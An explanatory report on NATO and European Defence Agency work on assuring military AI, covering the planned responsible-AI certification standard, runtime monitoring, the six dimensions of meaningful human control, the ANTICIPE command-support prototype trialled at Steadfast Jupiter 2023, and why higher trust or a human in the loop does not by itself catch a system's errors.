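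The list of subjects in *AISAMS26*, the NATO S&T Journal's call for extended versions of selected papers, is the best guide to the wider agenda. It includes robust AI, risk assessment, the security of frontier models, certification, and security "with interoperability" for Allied systems. It also includes terminology and metrics for assurance, which the editors evidently still considered worth discussing four years after the robustness paper. The list doesn't show whether the speakers agreed on any answers.

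NATO S&T Journal planned the special issue for autumn 2026. It asked the invited authors for papers of about 20 pages that significantly revised the originals, for instance by adding experiments or robustness tests. Prithviraj Dasgupta of the US Naval Research Laboratory led the five guest editors, who also included Kotras from the adoption team.

Anyone can read the journal free of charge, which is unusual in this field, but authors must first get their own authorities to clear a paper for public release. That requirement probably favours papers on methods and frameworks over papers that reveal how a system in service failed, so the issue is probably not a fair sample of what nations know about their own weaknesses.

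The panel also plans a specialists' meeting on AI vulnerabilities (IST-241) for 2026–2027 and a task group on "agentic" generative AI for the cybersecurity of coalition networks for 2026–2029, according to the Turkish Ministry of National Defence. Agentic systems carry out many steps on their own, and the chance of an error grows with each step. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 20 independent steps without an error only 82 per cent of the time.

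### The review board and its certification standard

Certification is a matter for the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, a separate NATO body, and none of this research gives anyone the authority to certify a system. Each member nation nominates one expert to the board. The expert may come from government, a university, a company or civil society, and may work in any field from computer science to philosophy.

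On 7 February 2023, the board began to develop a certification standard for responsible AI, due by the end of that year. NATO (2023) said the standard would turn the Principles of Responsible Use into concrete checks, "notably in terms of governability, traceability and reliability". The list does not mention explainability, perhaps because it is easier to check whether a developer kept records than whether an officer understood a result.

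NATO's published terms for the board describe a "process standard", which sets out the steps an organisation must follow. For the launcher detector, it might require the developer to define the intended use, test the detector in each season and record the results. A performance standard would instead require a particular result, such as finding 95 per cent of launchers in snow. One process standard can cover imagery analysis, cyber defence and many other uses, whereas performance thresholds have to be different for each use. But a poor detector could get through every step unless the process includes a point at which somebody must reject it.

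NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard once the board issues it, but member nations can choose whether to use the board's tools. A defence ministry that buys a targeting aid for its own army therefore has no duty to apply the standard, although nations own most of the weapons and sensors that would make up a coalition chain. The people in charge of NATO's AI projects must also periodically assess their own adherence to the principles, but this is weak evidence because a project's owner usually wants the project to go ahead.

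The board's instructions are also in some tension, since it must build trust in AI without raising "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption. Requiring nearly 3,000 trials without a failure would slow a project down, and whether that barrier is unnecessary depends on what happens when the system fails.

It would be natural for the board to draw on the IST Panel's work, but NATO's terms don't require it. NATO lists the inputs to the standard as experience from use cases, contributions from its own bodies, and good practice from outside, including companies, universities and civil society. The panel could contribute as part of a NATO body, but the terms don't name it. This seems like a missed opportunity, since even a standard that covers only process could require developers to report results for the worst tested condition alongside the average, or to test a coalition chain as a whole.

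### The European Defence Agency's white paper

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) covers engineering in more detail. The agency helps EU countries' defence ministries work together, and it offers the white paper as "food for thought", so the paper has even less formal force than the board's standard would have inside NATO. Ten of its sixteen authors worked for companies, among them Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. They know how such systems are built, but their employers have an interest in which rules ministries adopt.

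The white paper recommends a W-shaped development process. In the older V-shaped process, engineers work down from requirements to components, then test each level on the way back up. The W adds a second pass for the trained model, which engineers develop and check first on a "host" platform, such as a workstation, then again on the "target" platform that will carry it. The repetition is worthwhile because a detector that works well on a workstation may lose accuracy when engineers compress it to fit a drone's small computer.

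The European Defence Agency's *TAID Annex 03 Toolkits and Frameworks* proposes a ten-step process with a review and a period of testing after each phase. It criticises the current practice of training and testing models on a few carefully selected data sets, in isolation from the larger system that will contain them. Coalitions face the same problem on a larger scale.

The white paper recommends moving towards more runtime assurance. Tests before delivery cannot cover every condition in a war, so engineers add a monitor that checks the system while it operates. If the inputs drift, for example, the monitor could withhold the detector's marks. Unlike Lavigne and colleagues' operations centre, it can act on one case within a fraction of a second. But the monitor needs testing as much as the detector does, and when it intervenes, an operator may have to take over the search with very little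 warning.

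## Human oversight and trust in command and control

An operator who has to take over from a failing system within seconds is formally in charge but may be unable to do anything useful. Boardman and Butcher addressed this problem at IST-178, a workshop of the IST Panel. They presented an account of human control developed by HFM-178, an exploratory team of the Human Factors and Medicine Panel, the STO committee that studies health and human performance. The shared number is a coincidence.

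The team agreed on a working description of meaningful human control, which NATO STO published in its highlights for 2021. People have such control when they can make informed choices "in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems" to produce a desired effect or prevent an unwanted one. "AI-based systems" include drones and software that only handles information, such as decision support, so a headquarters can lose control of an AI system that has no weapon attached.

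### Approval without control

Boardman and Butcher divided control into six dimensions. To illustrate them, suppose that software advises a headquarters on where to place its air defence batteries. It recommends moving one from a bridge to an airfield, and the duty officer has to approve the move.

| Dimension | What the officer has |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | One click to approve, but a written justification to a general to refuse |
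| Ability to affect the system | Approval or rejection of the whole plan, with no way to leave one launcher at the bridge |
| Time | 90 seconds |
| Understanding of the situation | A map that doesn't show the brigade due to cross the bridge at dawn |
| Understanding of the system | No idea that the software gives weight to aircraft and fuel but none to troops on the move |
| Ability to predict the system | No warning that it will now move the reserve battery as well |

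The officer clicks "approve", and the battery leaves a few hours before the brigade arrives. The officer had almost no control over what happened, although an investigator could easily trace it because the log records a name, a time and a human decision.

Improving only one dimension would not have helped much. The brigade would still have been missing from the map if the officer had had an hour to study it instead of 90 seconds. With a complete map, the officer would have seen the danger but would still have had to choose between a bad plan and writing an awkward letter to a general.

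Boardman and Butcher rejected the single scale that engineers often use to describe automation, because control depends on several things that can vary separately. The scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic, with systems that propose actions for a person to approve somewhere in the middle. It would put the battery software at the same point as a tool whose user had ten minutes, a complete map and a way to amend the plan.

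They also distinguished meaningful control, which meets legal and ethical obligations, from effective control, which achieves the military result. An officer who studies every missile warning for five minutes may exercise careful judgement but will respond too late to stop the missiles. A fully automatic defence might stop every missile but leave nobody able to prevent it from firing at an airliner. A headquarters needs both kinds of control, and giving people more time to judge can make it somewhat less effective.

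### IST-157 and the ANTICIPE prototype

The IST Panel's task group on human control, IST-157, set out to write a technical report, build a prototype and try it in a major exercise. Seven nations and two NATO bodies took part. NATO C2COE, which had contributed two experts since 2017, was concerned that nations would use AI differently, so a coalition commander might have several dissimilar systems working side by side. A common standard for describing what the operator and the machine each do would let planners account for those differences.

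The prototype, ANTICIPE, helps staff keep track of a commander's critical information requirements, a short list of what the commander must know to make decisions, check the assumptions behind a plan or protect the force's own vital points. Staff write the list during planning and update it as the mission changes. *AI in support of complex decision-making* (Desclaux, 2019) describes how the prototype breaks each requirement into smaller parts. A "trigger" is an act, event or situation that may cause critical information to emerge. A "cue" is a weak signal that can look like background noise until somebody connects it to other information. Each cue is then linked to its "appearances" in the incoming data.

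Desclaux, a retired lieutenant general, illustrated this with a fictional conflict. NATO has deployed to a country called Tytan, whose neighbour Kamon may attack, and the air commander has ten critical requirements. The most urgent is to know whether Kamon or its proxies are preparing a major offensive. The example runs as follows:

1. A soldier warns a pilot by radio that tribal fighters near the town of Banju have shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles.
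2. The software matches the message to a cue, that the Elkaim militia has such missiles.
3. The cue belongs to a trigger, the behaviour of the Elkaim militias.
4. The trigger bears on the requirement about an offensive, so the staff see that the risk has changed.
5. They restrict helicopter flights and prepare air patrols over the area.

Border violations and the massing of military units are also cues for the same requirement. The software can take in documents, radio conversations, data links, radar tracks and news reports. It weights the cues and displays their appearances in views that resemble a radar screen and a seismograph.

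This design supports human control by letting an officer trace a warning back to the radio message and judge whether the soldier was likely to be right. People also curate the material at two points. But the weights matter a great deal, and an officer who doesn't know them may misread a display showing few or no warnings.

Desclaux also expected the tool to help avoid personal and organisational bias. That seems optimistic, because the requirements come from the commander's own plan. If the planners never considered an attack by sea, the tool will have no cue that matches a report of landing craft.

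### The trial at Steadfast Jupiter 2023

IST-157 planned to test ANTICIPE at NATO's Steadfast Jupiter exercise in 2020, but NATO cancelled the exercise because of the pandemic. The group delivered its report and prototype anyway, and set up a successor, IST-192, to run the experiment in 2022. The war in Ukraine then delayed the experiment again.

The trial finally took place at the 2023 exercise, which had 7,000 players and rehearsed the defence of an ally under Article 5 of NATO's treaty. According to NATO STO's 2023 highlights, a "Shadow HQ" used ANTICIPE for two weeks under the supervision of the IST-192 team. Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire*, an article on a French industry body's report, mentions a reduced headquarters of ten at the October exercise. The experiment's sample was therefore much smaller than the exercise's 7,000 players. Because the exercise was classified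 NATO Secret, the prototype first had to pass a security accreditation, which few research prototypes attempt.

*Human Considerations in Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control* (2023), a fact sheet from NATO Allied Command Transformation, says the study aimed to find out how ANTICIPE affects decisions in complex situations. The team studied trust, situational awareness, how well people and software worked together, and operators' mental workload. It also looked at user experience and possible effects on a headquarters' organisation and its "battle rhythm", the daily cycle of meetings and reports.

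The results for these are not public. NATO STO's summary gives no figures for them and does not describe how the team measured trust or workload. It describes the system's live performance as "not perfect". It also reports that ANTICIPE rose from technology readiness level 4, which on the usual nine-point scale means working in a laboratory, to level 6, which means working in a realistic setting. The team also wanted to assess "human readiness", but the summary gives no level for it.

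NATO STO calls the activity a clear success, citing the accreditation, the lessons for further development and the interest of visiting generals. Getting an experimental system into a secret exercise of this size was an achievement. But the generals' interest is weak evidence that the tool improved officers' decisions. A comparison with a similar staff working without it would provide much stronger evidence.

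The French industry report also sets ambitious targets for AI in command posts, using ANTICIPE and another French platform as examples. The targets include cutting the decision cycle from 24 hours to a few minutes and processing a hundred times as much information with the same staff. These are not results from the exercise. Meeting them would make one of the six dimensions of control harder to maintain, because an officer with a few minutes to absorb a hundred times as much information would have to take most of it on trust.

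### Why more trust can be worse

A rise in officers' trust in ANTICIPE in a later trial would be good news only if the tool were reliable enough to justify it. In the following invented example, a tool gives two officers the same 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 80 | 72 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 8 |
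| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Correct decisions in total | 80 | 88 |

Officer A would probably score higher on a trust questionnaire. Officer B relies on the tool less and avoids 16 of its 20 errors, but also rejects 8 good recommendations. About 95 per cent of the recommendations that officer B acts on are right, compared with 80 per cent for officer A.

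Which officer does better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong recommendation does harm w and rejecting a right one does harm r, officer A's mistakes do 20w of harm and officer B's do 4w + 8r. Officer B therefore does better if r is less than 2w. This is probably the case for recommendations to attack, since accepting a wrong one can kill civilians. Officer A probably does better with warnings to take shelter, since a false alarm wastes a few minutes and ignoring a real warning can be fatal.

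Measuring how often officers accept the tool's advice would not settle the question either. Someone who accepted 76 recommendations at random would rely on the tool as much as officer B, but would on average accept about 61 right ones and 15 wrong ones. Officer B does better by telling good recommendations from bad, which takes knowledge and time. At two minutes each, checking all 100 would take more than three hours.

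*Trusting machine intelligence* (2023) points out that the right level of trust can also vary with context. An officer might reasonably accept nearly all of a tool's advice on fuel deliveries but much less of its advice on enemy intentions.

Much research on trust deals with attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used a conjoint experiment to study what shapes US service members' trust in AI for strategic decisions. In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary several features of a hypothetical case to see which ones change people's answers. This method can show what makes service members more willing to trust a system, but not whether they would notice its mistakes.

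Combs and Vorm discussed trust and technology acceptance together in a paper at the IST-190 symposium in 2021. Research on technology acceptance is about why people adopt new tools. In its best-known model, which Fred Davis published in 1989, people's intention to use a tool depends on how useful and how easy to use they think it is. Trust is a natural addition for AI, because officers often can't check a recommendation before they act on it. But Streit, the symposium's evaluator, criticized the paper's evidence, so its account is better treated as a proposal than as an established finding about military users. Even with good evidence, acceptance would be an incomplete goal, because an officer who accepts a tool completely may also act on its mistakes.

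An exercise is a good place to measure warranted trust, because the people who wrote the scenario know whether the enemy was really about to attack. They could record each recommendation, whether it was right and what the officer did with it. NATO is likely to have more opportunities for this, because its Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger is building the Maven Smart System into the planning and running of its exercises. Exercise teams attended a demonstration of the system there in January 2026. The centre's *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises* (2026) calls it the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control platform.

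### What the person in the loop can't see

Many policies promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person is directly involved in the process. A human "on the loop" oversees an otherwise automatic process, and with a human "off the loop", nobody is involved. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that these phrases are comforting because they suggest that somebody is ultimately accountable, but that they suit simpler, linear systems.

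The main objection to relying on a human in the loop is that people can't catch errors they can't see. Suppose a tool like ANTICIPE reads 10,000 messages in a night and shows the duty officer 100 of them. If it has discarded a report about landing craft, the officer won't discover this by checking the 100 messages, however carefully, and neither will a second officer looking at the same screen. De Marchi and colleagues' missile detector, which someone has trained to ignore one type of missile, creates the same problem because it leaves no alert for anyone to question when that type appears.

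Human review still has some value despite the objection. Officer B caught 16 errors that officer A let through, all of them on the screen. But the objection means that an approval step protects against only some failures, and probably not the worst ones.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a useful distinction between control and oversight, which they say policy writers often confuse. Control is operational and happens in advance or in real time, while oversight works through policy and governance or after the event. The duty officer who rejects a recommendation exercises control in real time, and an engineer who makes the software display every report of enemy ships does so in advance. A team that reviews the discarded messages the next morning is doing oversight, which is too late for that night's decision but may improve later ones.

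### Control across a system's life

The Human Factors and Medicine Panel's later work suggests that, to meet this objection, an organisation has to build in human control throughout a system's life. In October 2021 the panel held a workshop in Berlin, HFM-322, where participants questioned groups of three or four experts online over six sessions. The sessions covered, among other subjects, design guidelines, ways to test for human control, and how an adversary might exploit that control. For instance, an opponent who knows that one officer must approve every alert could send enough decoys to overwhelm that officer.

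The keynote speakers disagreed somewhat about the main difficulty. Missy Cummings wanted to move the discussion from bans to meaningful certification. Daniele Amoroso thought that defining "meaningful human control" precisely was mainly a normative problem, not a technical one. Amoroso seems right about some of the six dimensions. An experiment can measure how many errors officers catch in 90 seconds, but somebody still has to decide how many missed errors are acceptable when lives depend on them.

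HFM-330, a longer study by the same panel, followed up the workshop's themes of organisation, design and testing. The STO released its report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). The group found broad agreement that human control is necessary but disagreement about what it means, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. It identified 17 candidate methods for achieving control and offered a model of how they interact. The methods are only candidates, and one that looks sensible on paper could still fail with tired staff in a real headquarters.

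The group treated control as a property of the whole organisation. This answers the objection better than another approval button would, because other people can see things the duty officer can't. For the landing craft, a buyer could insist on a test with attacks the planners had not foreseen. Commanders could have someone outside the planning staff review the list of cues. Trainers could show officers examples of what the software tends to miss.

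A small team could also check a random sample of the messages the software discards every day, though an officer with 90 seconds could not. If 1 per cent of the 9,900 discarded messages were important, a sample of 200 would contain at least one of them about 87 per cent of the time. Sampling would work badly if only one discarded message were vital, because a sample of that size would include it only about 2 per cent of the time.

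This work must continue after the system enters service. NATO STO notes that military requirements change as a conflict escalates or calms down, and that rules of engagement have to change with them. A filter that sensibly ignores fishing boats in peacetime might be dangerous a week later, so somebody needs the authority to change it quickly and enough knowledge of the software to do so safely.

Spreading control across an organisation also makes it easier to avoid blame. If the report about landing craft goes missing, the supplier can blame the planners who wrote the cues, the planners can blame the testers, and the testers can blame the duty officer who approved the night's summary. NATO's principles require clear human responsibility, so each of these tasks needs a named person with the time and authority to do it. Otherwise the duty officer is likely to take the blame, because their name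 is in the log.
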